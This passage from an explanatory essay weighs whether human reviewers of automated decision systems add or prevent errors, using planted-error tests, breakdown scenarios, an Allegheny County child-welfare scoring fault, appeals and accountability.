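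Such tests are much easier than comparing crew sizes by counting crashes. American airlines had only 74 crew-related accidents in ten years, but an agency can plant errors whenever it likes. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. With about 370 planted errors, an agency could measure a catch rate of around 40% to within five percentage points. It would also have to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturned.

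### Breakdowns, appeals and accountability

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone anticipated. A system with an excellent average record might fail completely when circumstances change, as many of Waymo's robotaxis did when they stopped during San Francisco's blackout.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1%. Reviewers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly overturn 0.1% of its correct decisions, so they add a net 2,200 or so errors a year. Then a faulty update makes every decision wrong. If the reviewers stop the system after an hour, and it would otherwise have run for a full day, they prevent about 9,600 errors. Over time, they would prevent more errors than they add if such a breakdown happened at least once every four years or so. The system's ordinary accuracy can't be used to estimate how often breakdowns will happen.

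This supports having a person who can stop the system, but not necessarily one who approves each decision. Someone who only watched for breakdowns could provide the same protection without adding 2,200 errors. But watching a system that almost never fails is tedious, and an automatic alarm may detect some breakdowns sooner.

People sometimes catch failures that nobody predicted. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score on a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Green mentions this study as an exception to the general evidence. One likely reason is that the staff had other information about the families, whereas many reviewers see little besides the system's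 output.

Appeals are another way to make human review more accurate, because people who have suffered from a mistake are more likely to complain. In the earlier example, the system gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong. If 30% of the people it treated wrongly appeal, and 2% of the others do, reviewers will hear 340 cases, of which 150, or 44%, are errors. The same reviewers who made things worse by checking every decision would now correct 60 errors and add about 6. They would also review about a thirtieth as many cases, so a right of appeal creates far fewer jobs than a rule that a person must check every decision.

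The other 350 people with wrong decisions would get nothing. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal. An agency could reduce this problem by explaining decisions clearly, making appeals free and checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

Some reasons for wanting a human involved have little to do with error rates. An official can consider circumstances that the rules did not anticipate, and many people find it dehumanizing for software to judge them. They may also reasonably want someone to answer for a decision that takes away their job or their child. These are good arguments for giving people a hearing, even if the person who hears them is no more accurate than the software. But an overseer can only answer for a decision they had the time and authority to change. When the system's design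 is at fault, the person who chose to use the system should answer for it, and a single agency head can do that for every decision the system makes.
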